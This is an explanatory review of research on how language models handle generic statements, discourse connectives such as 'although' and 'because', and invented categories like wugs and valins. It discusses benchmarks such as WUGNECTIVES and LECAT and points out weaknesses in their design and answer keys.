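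A model could identify principled attributes by prevalence alone, because they are usually the more common ones. The researchers therefore compared sentences like "Ducks lay eggs" with sentences like "Cars have radios". People think the share of cars with radios is slightly higher than the share of ducks that lay eggs, yet only egg-laying is characteristic. Seven of the twelve models rated attributes like egg-laying as more characteristic even after the researchers accounted for prevalence. The gap was largest, at more than three points on a scale from −3 to 3, in the two models trained to reason before answering. The other five models, including Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, showed no significant difference.

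Three of the seven successful models have only 7 or 8 billion weights, so success was not unique to GPT-4 and does not require enormous size. The test had only twelve sentences of each type, so a failure is weak evidence that a model lacks the distinction. A success is also less impressive because the question explained what to look for.

Abassy and colleagues also ran a causal test, which the work on "all" and "some" lacks. In six models of 7 to 9 billion weights, they found the direction in the internal activity that went with higher ratings of how characteristic an attribute is. They then shifted the activity in that direction while the model judged whether a generic was acceptable. The acceptability ratings rose in all six models, by 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 8B, while a shift of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect. When the shift was no larger than the differences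 between real sentences, the effect shrank to 0.4 points or less and vanished in one model. So most of these models do use how characteristic an attribute is when they judge generics, but not heavily.

The models' responses depended most on whether they judged the statement to be true. How striking or dangerous an attribute is had no effect, although Leslie thinks this is why people accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria". The models identified carrying malaria as alarming, but this didn't make them more likely to accept the generic.

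These sentences about wings, eggs and radios concern familiar kinds, so the models could draw on what they had learned about airplanes and ducks. A model given only the sentence "wugs have blue feet", in its prompt or its training text, has no such background on wugs. The grammar doesn't show whether blue feet are part of being a wug or just common among wugs, so the model would have to rely on what it has learned about similar animals or on more information from the speaker.

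## "Because" and "although": what discourse connectives reveal about an unfamiliar thing

A speaker can state an attribute of an unfamiliar thing outright, as in "Wugs have blue feet", or reveal something about it without stating it. Britton, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *On the influence of discourse connectives on the predictions of humans*, discuss sentences like "She's a lawyer at Sullivan & Co, but she isn't a bad person." A listener who has never heard of the firm can conclude that the speaker thinks badly of its lawyers. If the speaker had used "and" instead of "but", the listener would have much less reason to think so.

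Discourse connectives, such as "but", "because", "although" and "for example", are words or phrases that mark the relation between two clauses. Brubaker and colleagues built WUGNECTIVES, the benchmark with the sentence about wugs and leafy vegetables, to test what models can learn about invented things from connectives. Most earlier research tested whether models could use known facts to choose the connective.

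### Choosing the connective

Someone asked to join "I prefer Dubai to New York" and "I hate snowy winters" will use "because" and not "although", since they know that New York has snowy winters and Dubai doesn't. Researchers have long tested programs on this task.

Older language models could not reliably choose the right kind of connective when they had to rely on what the sentences meant. In *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*, Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021) gave models contexts that called for either a causal connective ("so" or "therefore") or a concessive one ("however", "instead" or "nevertheless"). A model only had to pick a word from the right group, but none could handle both kinds of context. The models did better on other sentences, where the researchers suspected that shallower clues had helped them.

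Another approach is to check whether a connective changes what a model expects next. In a story by the psychologists Ming Xiang and Gina Kuperberg, a student fails a history exam, goes home and celebrates wildly. This seems odd, but less so if the last sentence begins with "even so". Britton and colleagues wrote similar stories in Italian and Mandarin and measured how unexpected the key verb, such as "celebrated", was to GPT-2 models. The Chinese models responded to the connective and to the story's plausibility, but did not reliably reproduce the reversal in expectations that "even so" causes in people. The Italian models responded to neither the connective nor plausibility. The models were small, and the researchers think the main problem was that their vocabularies lacked many of the verbs.

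Newer models do much better when the sentences are simple and about familiar things. In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) had models choose between "able" and "unable" in sentences like "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam." With "yet" in place of "so", the answer changes to "unable". To stop models from simply pairing "so" with "able", the researchers added sentences like "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team." Llama 3 with 8 billion weights had an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 means no mistakes, and Mistral 7B had 0.80. The test set had only 30 samples, which the researchers had checked by hand.

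To examine how the models use the connective, Bhattacharyya and Wein also took a model's internal activity at "so" and inserted it at "yet" in the matching sentence. This could flip the answer in the early or middle layers, but not in the late ones. When they swapped the activity at the last word of the prompt instead, the answer flipped in the middle layers. So Llama appears to encode the relation when it processes the connective and to determine its answer later. Some of its layers favoured "unable" whatever the right answer was.

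In all these tests, the model can use what it knows about exams, rules and cities. Brubaker and colleagues prevented this by using invented names. Their benchmark gives the model the connective, and the model has to work out the facts.

### Three kinds of conclusion

The simplest sentences are about categories. When a speaker says, "I like wugs, for example, daxes are nice", "for example" marks the second clause as an instance of the first. Finding daxes nice is an instance of liking wugs only if daxes are wugs, so the listener can conclude that they are. The listener couldn't conclude this if the speaker had said "and daxes are nice".

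Other sentences express preferences, like the one about wugs and leafy vegetables. From "Although I hate islands, I prefer Wugsville to Daxburgh", the listener can conclude that Wugsville is an island. Changing either "although" to "because" or "hate" to "love" reverses the conclusion.

This works like multiplying signs. Let *s* be +1 if the speaker loves the attribute and −1 if they hate it. Let *c* be +1 if the connective is causal, like "because", and −1 if it is concessive, like "although". Then

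$$a = s \times c$$

where *a* is +1 if the preferred thing has the attribute and −1 if it doesn't. For "Although I hate islands", *a* is (−1) × (−1) = +1, so Wugsville is an island. Bhattacharyya and Wein's sentences follow the same rule, with "able" as +1 and "unable" as −1.

The rest are about time. "Daxday happened once Wugfest took place" means that Wugfest started first, because "once" introduces the event that had to come first. "Once Wugfest took place, Daxday happened" means the same, though it names the events in the opposite order. "Wugfest happened even before Daxday took place" also means that Wugfest started first. Brubaker and colleagues used only the verbs "happened", "took place" and "occurred", which don't by themselves indicate when an event started.

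### The design of the benchmark

The benchmark contains 740 sentences with 41 different connectives. Some connectives belong to more than one group. "Because", for example, can indicate both a reason and an order in time.

| Relation | Sentences | Connectives | Some of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 100 | 5 | for example, such as, in particular |
| Cause | 200 | 10 | because, since, so, therefore |
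| Concession | 200 | 10 | although, but, however, despite that |
| Time | 240 | 24 | before, after, once, then |

(The paper lists twice as many sentences for cause and concession, which would bring the total to 1,140. Halving them gives 740, so it probably counts each of these sentences twice.)

The sentences about preferences cover ten attributes, five for kinds of thing, such as being insects or string instruments, and five for places, such as being an island or having mountains nearby. Each sentence is attributed to a named person and followed by a question such as "From this, is it true that wugsville is an island?" Brubaker and colleagues worded the question in 12 ways, which gives 8,880 items. For category, cause and concession, the model had to answer "Yes" or "No", and for time, it had to name the event that started first.

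The researchers tested 17 open models from 2024 and early 2025, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Eight had learned only to predict text, and another eight were versions of the same models with further training in following instructions. For these 16, they compared the probabilities each model gave to the two possible answers. The remaining model, Qwen2.5-DS, has 14 billion weights and had further training on the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek R1. It wrote out its own reasoning before answering.

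### The results

All 17 models performed at chance on concession. This held whether the connective introduced the speaker's likes and dislikes, as in "Although I hate islands, I prefer Wugsville to Daxburgh", or the clause that goes against them, as in "I hate islands, but I prefer Wugsville to Daxburgh." The models did especially badly when "although" or "even though" opened the sentence, often scoring below chance.

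Of the 17 models, 13 scored at least 5 percentage points above chance both on causal connectives that introduce the reason, like "because", and on those that introduce the result, like "so". Only Qwen2.5-DS scored above 75% on both.

Most models were at chance on categories too, except for the Qwen2.5 models with at least 7 billion weights. Qwen2.5-DS did best, with 82%. The models averaged only 53% with "for instance" and 63% with "for example", which is a little surprising for such common phrases. They may be hard partly because "for example" joins two statements, and the reader has to work out why one is an instance of the other, while "such as" joins the names of two things directly, as in "feps such as blickets".

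In the tests about time, most models' scores varied a lot with the type of connective. Qwen2.5-DS and the larger Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models trained to follow instructions were more consistent.

### Answering without reading the connective

Success on the causal sentences is weak evidence that the models understand "because". A model could ignore the connective and simply assume that people prefer things with attributes they love and avoid things with attributes they hate:

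| Sentence begins | Is Wugsville an island? | Answer of a model that ignores the connective |
|---|---|---|
| Because I love islands | Yes | Yes |
| Because I hate islands | No | No |
| Although I love islands | No | Yes |
| Although I hate islands | Yes | No |

Such a model would get every causal sentence right and every concessive one wrong. Brubaker and colleagues say that their sentences also depend on words such as "love", "hate" and "prefer", which are nearly impossible to separate from the connective. They assume that models understand these words, but in the causal sentences these words alone are enough to get the answer.

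People would probably do the same without a connective. Someone who hears "I hate islands. I prefer Wugsville to Daxburgh" will gather that Wugsville isn't an island. *The online processing of causal and concessive discourse connectives* (Köhne-Fuetterer, Drenhaus and colleagues, 2021) describes evidence that people expect causal relations by default. Readers process them faster than other relations, and writers more often leave out the connective when the relation is causal. "Because" therefore adds little to what the listener would already assume, while "although" has to overturn that assumption. Giving the models the same sentences without a connective would be an obvious check, but Brubaker and colleagues don't report one.

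The concessive sentences are therefore the real test of whether a model uses the connective. Models that sometimes ignore "although" would be expected to score below chance on sentences that open with it, as these models did. But a model that always ignored the connective would score close to 0% on concessive sentences, and these models averaged about 50%, so ignoring it cannot fully explain the results.

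The models may have registered "although" but handled it unreliably, or they may have mostly given the same answer whatever the sentence, which would also score about 50%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that most of 29 models had a fixed bias toward "Yes" or "No" on simple questions about what follows from statements of probability. Only nine did better than a baseline designed to expose such guessing. Brubaker and colleagues don't report how often each model answered "Yes", so we can't tell these explanations apart. But a fixed bias would also lower the scores on cause, and most models were above chance there.

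### Picking the first event

The questions about time have a different shortcut. Brubaker and colleagues worked out what a program would score if it always chose the event that the sentence mentions first, or always chose the one it mentions last:

| Rule | "Before", "then", "later" and similar | "After", "once", "since" and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the first event | 92.5% | 56.4% |
| Choose the last event | 7.5% | 43.6% |

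Most of the 12 connectives in the "then" group have to come between the two events, as in "Wugfest happened, then Daxday took place." Only "before" and "even before" can open a sentence and reverse the order. A model can therefore score well on this group by assuming that events happened in the order they are mentioned, so a high score shows very little about whether it understands the connectives. Most connectives like "once" can go at the front or in the middle, so assuming either the order mentioned or its reverse does little better than guessing.

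A model that understood both groups should do about equally well on them, but most models didn't. The shortcut would explain this, though the researchers couldn't confirm that the models used it. They would have had to alter the models' internal activity, as Bhattacharyya and Wein did.

Some of the questions about time used "even though", as in "Wugfest happened even though Daxday took place." The benchmark's answer is that Daxday started first. The five best models did much worse on these questions than on the other questions about time. Brubaker and colleagues took this as more evidence that models find concession hard, since "even though" usually marks it.

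But the expected answer is doubtful, because "The picnic happened even though a storm took place" is also true if the storm broke out halfway through the picnic. "Even though" can introduce anything that might have prevented or spoiled an event, including something that started after the event did. A model that does not clearly choose between the two events may still understand the sentence. The scores on preferences are better evidence of a problem with concession.

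### Size, further training and frequency

Larger models were not reliably better. Brubaker and colleagues estimated an average gain of about 0.8 percentage points for each extra billion weights. Chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about one time in ten, so they concluded that size made no clear difference. But at that rate, the gap between their smallest and largest models would be about 11 points, so the study may have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

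Training models to follow instructions made almost no difference on average, even though every prompt ended with an instruction on how to answer. The questions were simple enough that following that instruction probably wasn't the hard part.

Qwen2.5-DS, which was trained on written reasoning, did about 6 points better than the text-prediction version of the same model and 8 points better than the version trained to follow instructions. It improved on every relation except concession. It is hard to know whether the training itself made the difference, because Qwen2.5-DS was also the only model that could write out its reasoning before answering. Working through *s* × *c* in writing should be easier than answering immediately, but surprisingly, it didn't help with "although".

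Models may also do worse on "although" than on "because" because "although" is less common in their training data. To check this, Brubaker and colleagues counted how often each connective occurs in Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models. If frequency were the problem, models should do better on the more common connectives. But the correlations between frequency and performance ranged from −0.27 to 0.15, none was significant, and 12 of the 17 were negative.

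The researchers acknowledge that their count doesn't separate a word's different meanings. "Since" can mean "because" or "after", "while" can mean "although" or "during the time that", and nobody can sort these out across so much text. Britton and colleagues make a related point about "but", which can mark either a contrast ("today is sunny, but yesterday was rainy") or a concession. A model might have read "but" billions of times and only a small share of them as a concession. The evidence against frequency is therefore stronger for words like "although", which have one main use, than for words like "while".

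### The same sentences with real names

Brubaker and colleagues then tested whether the models were bad at these connectives in general or only when they had to learn something new from them. They wrote similar sentences about real things, such as "I like birds. For example, sparrows are nice." In the sentences about preferences, the conclusion always matched the facts. For example, if someone says that they prefer Sicily to Spain although they hate islands, the right answer to "Is Sicily an island?" is "Yes".

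The models did better on these sentences, and larger models did better than smaller ones for every relation. Models with fewer than 8 billion weights still had trouble with concession.

A model could answer all these questions from stored knowledge alone, and larger models have stored more facts, which is probably why they did better. Some smaller models may have lacked the facts, but that should have hurt them equally after "because" and "although". They did worse after "although", so the sentence itself seems to have led them to wrong answers.

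The comparison supports using invented names. The larger models appear to understand connectives fairly well when the names are real, but not when they are invented. If Brubaker and colleagues had tested only real names, they would probably have concluded that models learn to understand connectives as they get larger.

### How firm are the right answers?

Brubaker and colleagues treat the expected conclusions as entailments because, they argue, a thing either has each attribute or lacks it. But some of their ten attributes are vague. Mountains that are "nearby" can be ten miles away or a hundred. A skier who knows that the Alps are an hour or so from Munich might still say "Although I love having mountains nearby, I prefer Munich to Innsbruck". By the benchmark's rule, this entails that Munich has no mountains nearby. What counts as a college town is also somewhat unclear. A model that gives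 the "wrong" answer about such places may just be allowing for this vagueness.

The expected answer is more certain when the speaker hates the attribute. "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer kale to spinach" sounds natural, and both are leafy vegetables. The speaker dislikes them all but dislikes kale less. This is presumably why the researchers couldn't agree whether the less-preferred thing has the attribute. Their disagreement doesn't affect the question they did ask, because the preferred thing is a leafy vegetable either way.

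The paper also seems to contain a mistake. It concludes from the example "Although I prefer wugs to daxes, I hate leafy vegetables" that wugs are *not* leafy vegetables. But preferring wugs clashes with hating leafy vegetables only if wugs *are* leafy vegetables, which is the reasoning the paper uses everywhere else. If the answer key contains the same mistake, models were marked wrong for some correct answers on concessive sentences, and their true scores would be different. This probably doesn't affect the main result, because the models did worst on sentences like "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", for which the paper gives the correct answer.

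Prior associations with the invented words are unlikely to explain the scores on concession, because the researchers checked that the models had no general preference for one name over another. But a model has probably learned that the endings of names such as "Wugsville" and "Fepopolis" usually go with towns and cities, which might make it less likely to call Wugsville an island. Because half the right answers are "Yes" and half are "No", this bias would pull the score toward 50% but not below it.

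### Concession is harder for people too

Adults understand concession quickly. Köhne-Fuetterer and colleagues showed 32 German speakers a picture of a kitchen containing a waffle, a cake, a pretzel and some cheese. The participants heard that Marc wanted a sweet snack, and the next sentence began with either "therefore" or "nevertheless". They kept looking at the waffle and the cake after "therefore", but after "nevertheless" their eyes began to move to the pretzel and the cheese before the speaker had named any food.

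They still made more mistakes with concession. After each story, they answered a question such as "Does Marc get something salty?" They were right 84% of the time after causal connectives and 78% after concessive ones. The whole difference came from questions with the answer "yes", on which they scored 83% and 70%. The researchers suggest that it is hard to answer "yes" about "salty" when the speaker has mentioned only "sweet" and the listener has to work out that a pretzel is salty.

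The wug sentences pose a similar problem. After "Although I hate islands, I prefer Wugsville to Daxburgh", the listener has to infer that Wugsville is an island, even though the speaker hates islands and never says Wugsville is one.

In two further experiments, Köhne-Fuetterer and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brains of people reading similar stories, 16 in German and 14 in English. Concessive connectives produced a larger response than causal ones. The researchers think the readers may have been revising what they expected to happen next. Scholman, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Part Discourse Markers in Chinese*, describe similar evidence, including a finding that people remember sentences with "but" less accurately than sentences with "because". *How Robust Is Discourse Processing for Native Readers?* cites many studies in which people processed concessive sentences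 more slowly than causal ones and made more errors when completing them.

The usual explanation is that a concession requires an extra step. Scholman and colleagues give the example of a puppy that hears a bell. If she barks, the reader's expectation is met, but if she "nevertheless" stays calm, the reader has to work out what the bell would normally lead to and then accept that it didn't happen. In the wug sentences, the reader doesn't know what would normally happen, because that depends on what a wug is. They have to assume that some expectation failed and then work out which fact about wugs would have created it.

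Scholman and colleagues also tested whether signaling a concession early makes it easier to process. Chinese speakers often mark both clauses, with *suiran* ("although") in one and *danshi* ("but") in the other. In two experiments, readers were no faster at *danshi* when *suiran* came before it. The researchers think this may be because Chinese readers rely more on context to work out how clauses are related. They would have much less context for an invented thing.

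Brubaker and colleagues suggest that the models' trouble with concession is related to people's. The comparison is loose, because people scored 78% on the questions about pretzels, which is far above chance. But those participants already knew what pretzels are, and people might well do worse on wugs. Brubaker and colleagues report no human scores on their own sentences. The experiments on how preschoolers learn words from surrounding sentences don't show how people would do either, because they dealt with explanations, not concessions.

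### Would stronger models do better?

The paper limits its conclusions to the models it tested, the largest of which had 14 billion weights. The benchmark is public, but nobody seems to have published scores on it for the leading models of 2026.

Sadhu's tests with invented kinds give some reason to expect better scores. GPT-5-mini almost always changed its answer when a new message overturned its earlier conclusion, and dropping an expected conclusion is part of understanding a concession. But those messages stated the new fact outright, while a model that reads "Although I hate islands" has to infer it.

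Some evidence also suggests that recent models still struggle to work out what speakers mean. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people on sentences containing "if" in several languages. The models matched people on control items, where the answer followed from the sentence alone, but did significantly worse on items that required working out what the speaker meant.

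More reasoning may not always help. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how thinking for longer before answering affects models. One example is "Some boys play", from which most people conclude that not all of them do, though this is only an implicature. The researchers asked models whether they would draw that conclusion, first with thinking off and then with it on.

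Thinking made Qwen3-8B less likely to conclude "not all" from "some" (by 28 percentage points) and "not both" from "or" (by 36 points). Of 40 open models, 30 showed a reliable drop for at least one of the two words. GPT-5 also became more literal when it thought harder, by about 20 points for each word, but DeepSeek-V4 became less literal. With only 128 tokens of thinking, Qwen3-8B was much more likely to conclude "not all" from "some", and it became more literal only with longer thinking. The models seem to consider the ordinary reading early on and then reject it.

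But thinking improved inferences that depend on context. Kou and colleagues give the example of someone who answers "I wore gloves" when asked whether they left fingerprints, which a listener understands as "no". On one set of such indirect answers, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points.

Concession has something in common with both. A listener has to combine the connective with the rest of the sentence, as with the gloves. But a strict reader could also object that the speaker never said Wugsville was an island, and answer "No". A model that did this for every sentence about preferences would be right half the time, because half the right answers are "No". This could explain why Qwen2.5-DS, which reasons in writing, was at chance on concession, but not why it scored above 75% on cause, where a strict reader could make the same objection.

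The 12 question wordings in WUGNECTIVES could help settle this. Some are strict, such as "Can we conclude from this that…", and others are looser, such as "Does this suggest that…" or "If you heard this, would you think that…" A model that can interpret "although" but sticks to the literal meaning should answer "Yes" more often to the looser questions, while a model that can't interpret "although" should do equally badly on all of them. But Brubaker and colleagues report the average over all 12.

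## Invented categories written into a training corpus

Brubaker and colleagues' models learned about Wugsville only from a sentence in the prompt. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) instead adds invented categories to a model's training text and tests which kinds of statement teach the model what a category is like. It also looks for the same patterns in existing models and their training text.

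They wanted to know whether a model that has learned that airplanes are fast also expects red airplanes to be fast, and whether it expects this less of airplanes with broken engines.

### Scoring an attribute

Mun and colleagues give a model the start of a sentence, such as "Airplanes are", and look at the probability it assigns to the attribute "fast" as the next word. They compare this with the probability of whichever word the model ranks highest:

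$$G = \log p(\text{attribute} \mid x) - \log p(\text{likeliest word} \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the start of the sentence. *G* is 0 if the attribute is the most likely next word, and negative otherwise. Suppose a model gives "fast" a probability of 0.05 after "Airplanes are", and its most likely next word is "a", with 0.20. With natural logarithms, *G* is −3.00 − (−1.61), or −1.39. If "fast" fell to 0.002 after "Airplanes with broken engines are" and the most likely word stayed at 0.20, *G* would be −4.61.

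A model that has learned the attribute and knows when it applies should give scores in this order, from highest to lowest:

| Context | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Strengthening | Airplanes with strong engines are fast |
| None | Airplanes are fast |
| Irrelevant | Red airplanes are fast |
| Weakening | Airplanes with broken engines are fast |
| Contradictory | Slow airplanes are fast |

The bare sentence and the one about red airplanes should score about the same, so the researchers allow a small difference between them. They compare each sentence with the one below it, for four comparisons in total. The pass rate is the share of comparisons that come out in the expected order, and chance is 50%.

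The scores agree fairly well with what models write. Mun and colleagues had existing models complete prompts such as "Red airplanes are known for being", and another language model judged whether the attribute could be inferred from the completions. Its judgments correlated with the scores at 0.88, but this was calculated from only 12 averages.

A model can learn that strong engines make airplanes faster and still fail the test, because *G* also depends on the probability of the other word. If the phrase "Airplanes with strong engines are" raised the probability of "fast" from 0.05 to 0.08 but also made "more" the most likely word, at 0.40, *G* would fall from −1.39 to −1.61.

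The bottom of the expected order is also questionable. One weakening sentence in the test is "Plastic pigs are intelligent", and the contradictory one is "Unintelligent pigs are intelligent". Both are false, and it isn't obvious which should be less probable. Mun and colleagues report no human ratings to settle this. The contradictory sentences also contain the attribute's opposite, and opposites like "slow" and "fast" often appear near each other in text, so "slow" might raise the probability of "fast" by association alone. The easier version of COMPS has the same weakness.

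### Larger models favour the bare sentence

Mun and colleagues tested ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, and two sizes of OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion. They chose these models because their developers also published the training text. The test covered 199 pairs of a category and an attribute. People had supplied 100 of the pairs in earlier studies: 50 about objects (lemons are yellow), 34 about nationalities (Japanese people are hardworking) and 16 about gender (men are childish). The other 99 used attributes that the models tended to produce.

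| Should score higher | Should score lower | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| No context | Irrelevant context | 71.4% in the smallest Pythia, 95.5% in two of the larger ones |
| Strengthening context | No context | 81.9% in the smallest Pythia, 51.3% in Pythia 6.9B, 49.7% in OLMo 3 32B |
| Irrelevant context | Weakening context | 44.7 to 58.3% across sizes |
| Weakening context | Contradictory context | 10.1 to 24.1% across sizes |

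Mun and colleagues count the rise from 71.4% to 95.5% as better generalisation to irrelevant contexts. That interpretation is generous, because the comparison only requires the bare sentence to score at least about as high as the one with the added context. A model that gave "fast" a high score after "Airplanes are" and a very low one after "Red airplanes are" would pass.

The rise and the fall are probably the same trend. As models grow, the bare sentence's score rises relative to that of sentences with any added context, whether redness or a strong engine. Mun and colleagues suggest that larger models have memorised the bare association more firmly. Writers usually state attributes of a kind as bare generics, so a model that predicts text well should predict "fast" after "Airplanes are", and may predict something about the engines after "Airplanes with strong engines are".

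### Five kinds of statement

Mun and colleagues sorted the ways in which a text can connect a category to an attribute into five kinds. Their examples come from the Pile, the text that Pythia learned from:

| Kind of statement | Category and attribute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim repetition | skyscraper, tall | a definition of a skyscraper as a tall building |
| Instance | woman, empathetic | a description of one woman as calm, collected and empathetic |
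| Exception | moose, large | a hunter who hated to shoot "such a small moose" |
| Strengthening context | oven, hot | cooks who fetched charcoal every day to keep the ovens hot |
| Weakening context | knife, sharp | two kitchen knives, "both blunt and rusted" |

An exception and a weakening context both describe a member that lacks the attribute, but only the weakening context gives a reason, such as rust.

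For each pair, the researchers sampled up to 4,000 excerpts from the training text and had a language model classify them. Its labels matched one researcher's on 83% of a sample of 115. They then checked whether models did better on pairs with more of a given kind of statement.

They also measured how strongly the two words go together, with pointwise mutual information (PMI). This compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if each occurred independently of the other:

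$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log_2 \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

*Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, a Stanford textbook appendix, calculates PMI from a small table of Wikipedia word counts. "Cherry" has a probability of 0.0415 and "pie" 0.0437, so by chance they would occur together with a probability of about 0.0018. The actual probability is 0.0377, about 21 times higher, which gives a PMI of 4.38. "Information" and "data" occur together nine times as often as "cherry" and "pie", but their PMI is only 0.09 because both words are common. PMI is also biased toward very rare words, which tend to get very high values.

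PMI doesn't account for how the words are related. An article on why airplanes are not as fast as they used to be would count towards the link between "airplane" and "fast", just as an advertisement for a fast airplane would.

### Weak correlations

The correlations were small. Models with up to 410 million weights did no better on pairs with a high PMI. In Pythia models with a billion weights or more, the correlation was between 0.07 and 0.14, and it was statistically significant only in the largest model, at 0.13. For strengthening contexts, the only significant correlation was 0.16, in OLMo 3 32B, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation between pairs. Pairs with more verbatim repetition and more exceptions tended to do slightly worse, but none of those correlations was significant.

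At the extremes, models did badly on blueberries being rich in antioxidants and hamsters being nocturnal. Verbatim repetition made up 67% of the excerpts for the blueberry pair and 40% for the hamster pair, compared with about 1% for a typical pair. OLMo 3 did best on pairs such as scissors and sledgehammers each being dangerous, for which strengthening contexts made up 19 to 32% of the excerpts, compared with a typical 6%.

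The nature of an attribute could explain both the kind of text people write about it and the model's score, so verbatim repetition may not be the cause of rigid knowledge. How dangerous scissors are depends on whether they are open and who is holding them, so people write about those circumstances, and it is easy to think of a context that should make "dangerous" more probable. It is harder to think of such a context for "nocturnal", because hardly anything makes a hamster more nocturnal.

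Controlled rearing, as in the experiments on verbs, can show how the training text affects what a model learns. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) used a version of it on OLMo 2. The researchers edited short stretches of the model's original training text and retrained the model on them. They picked facts that the model had just learned, such as the capital of a country, and replaced the documents in which both names appeared. The model then did worse on those facts, so documents containing both names do help. But it still scored 31 to 67 percentage points higher than a program that always gives the most common answer. The model failed to learn the facts only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, up to 44% of the text.

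### Valins are poor, pezzdens are fast

Mun and colleagues controlled everything their model was trained on. They started with TinyStories, a collection of stories in simple language for small children, and invented two categories: valins, who are poor, and pezzdens, which are fast. A language model wrote several kinds of short stories about them. In a repetition story, the valins are poor and the roof leaks. In an exception story, a valin called Tara is not poor, without explanation. In the context stories, valins are poor because of a flood, or not poor because they have won a prize.

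The researchers inserted a story at every hundredth sample and trained models with 68 million weights from scratch. Some models got only one kind of story. Others got all of them, either shuffled or in order of difficulty, starting with repetition and ending with contexts. The results are averages over the two categories and over the last quarter of training:

| Stories about the category | Overall pass rate | Bare sentence at least as high as irrelevant context |
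|---|---|---|
| All kinds, shuffled | 51% | 62% |
| All kinds, easy to hard | 49% | 46% |
| Strengthening and weakening contexts | 49% | 35% |
| Verbatim repetition | 47% | 90% |
| Instances | 45% | 56% |
| Exceptions | 41% | 17% |

Mun and colleagues conclude that models learn flexible knowledge best from a diverse mixture and that repetition reduces it. The order of the overall rates supports this, but every rate is close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best model is four points ahead of the one trained on repetition alone.

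The separate comparisons are more informative. A strengthening context raised the attribute above the bare sentence 62% of the time in the models trained on contexts, but only 3% of the time in those trained on repetition. The stories are the only plausible cause of this large difference.

The test sentences for the other comparisons are flawed because they put the context in different positions. Irrelevant and contradictory words come before the name, as in "The short valins are poor" and "The rich valins are poor", while strengthening and weakening contexts come after it, as in "The valins with no coins are poor" and "The valins with a lot of coins are poor". A model that had learned only that "poor" follows "valins are" would correctly rank irrelevant contexts above weakening ones, but it would wrongly rank contradictory contexts above weakening ones and strengthening contexts below the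 bare sentence. It would pass two of the four comparisons.

This is almost exactly what the models trained on repetition did. It also fits the results for every set of stories. All the models ranked irrelevant contexts above weakening ones at least 86% of the time, even those trained only on repetition, which had never seen a story with a weakening context. All the models also ranked weakening contexts above contradictory ones at most 13% of the time. Comparing "with no coins" directly with "with a lot of coins" would avoid the problem because the two sentences have the same structure, but the test checks the expected order only between neighbouring kinds of context.

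The models trained on exceptions never had a default association between valins and poverty, because the stories about Tara were not allowed to mention that valins are usually poor. Mun and colleagues' statement that exceptions largely erase this association therefore needs some care.

### What a small model can show

Because the researchers chose the stories, this experiment can show causation, which the analysis of Pythia and OLMo could not. It shows that the kind of statement alone can change how a model responds to context. It is much weaker evidence about how large the effect is or whether it holds for other categories.

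There were only two categories, each tested with a dozen sentences. A pass rate of 62% means that a comparison came out right at 62% of the late checkpoints, not for 62% of categories. The margins of error are also calculated from those checkpoints, so they don't show how much the results would change if the researchers trained again. Nadkarni and colleagues got somewhat different results even when they retrained on the same text in the same order, so they ran everything three to five times.

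The two models trained on all kinds of story went through a larger collection once, while the others went through a smaller one four times. Some of the small benefit of mixing could also come from the larger number of different stories.

Mun and colleagues filtered attribute words such as "fast", "faster" and "fastest" out of the ordinary stories, so the models could learn about being fast only from stories about pezzdens. This rules out other sources for what the models learned, but it also makes "fast" almost as new to them as "pezzden". By contrast, a large model trained on text about wugs with blue feet has already learned a good deal about feet and blue.

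Experiments with larger models gave similar results on repetition. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) trained existing models further on invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lions. One version of the text stated each fact directly in ten different wordings, and the other only implied it. In an illustration with real names, London is red, Paris is green, Rome is blue, and the capital of France is green, which implies that Paris is the capital of France.

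After training on either version, Llama 3 8B answered simple questions about the facts perfectly. When asked which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, which requires combining two facts, it was right 38.8% of the time after training on the direct statements and 92.5% after the indirect ones. The models trained on the direct statements were about as likely to continue "The capital city of Andoria is not" with "Copperton" as they were when the "not" was left out. They had learned little more than which words go together, like a model that had learned only to put "poor" after "valins are".

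Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, found that the benefit of varied text depends on model size. They trained OLMo 2 models on new scientific papers, legal opinions and medical cases, keeping the amount of text equal. Some models were trained on the same documents repeatedly, some on paraphrases, and some on the same content rewritten as blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions and answers. In one test of a model with 7 billion weights, accuracy on questions that required inference was 41.3% before this training, 42.1% after repetition, 41.7% after paraphrases and 50.9% after the rewritten versions.

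The model with 1 billion weights gained little from the rewritten versions, and larger models gained more. Mun and colleagues' model is about 15 times smaller still, so their experiment may well understate how much a mixture of statements would help a large model. Neither of these studies dealt with categories, though, and learning what valins in general are like is a further step from learning the capital of Andoria.

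### Stereotypes

A stereotype has the same form as any other belief about a category, and a model can learn "men are childish" from text just as it learns "lemons are yellow". Fifty of the 199 pairs are stereotypes about nationality or gender, and the valins imitate a social group. The test rewards a model for extending an attribute to irrelevant contexts, such as expecting Japanese people to be hardworking whatever else a sentence mentions. This kind of extension is also what people object to in stereotyping. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that memorising and generalising harmful stereotypes is a problem in itself.

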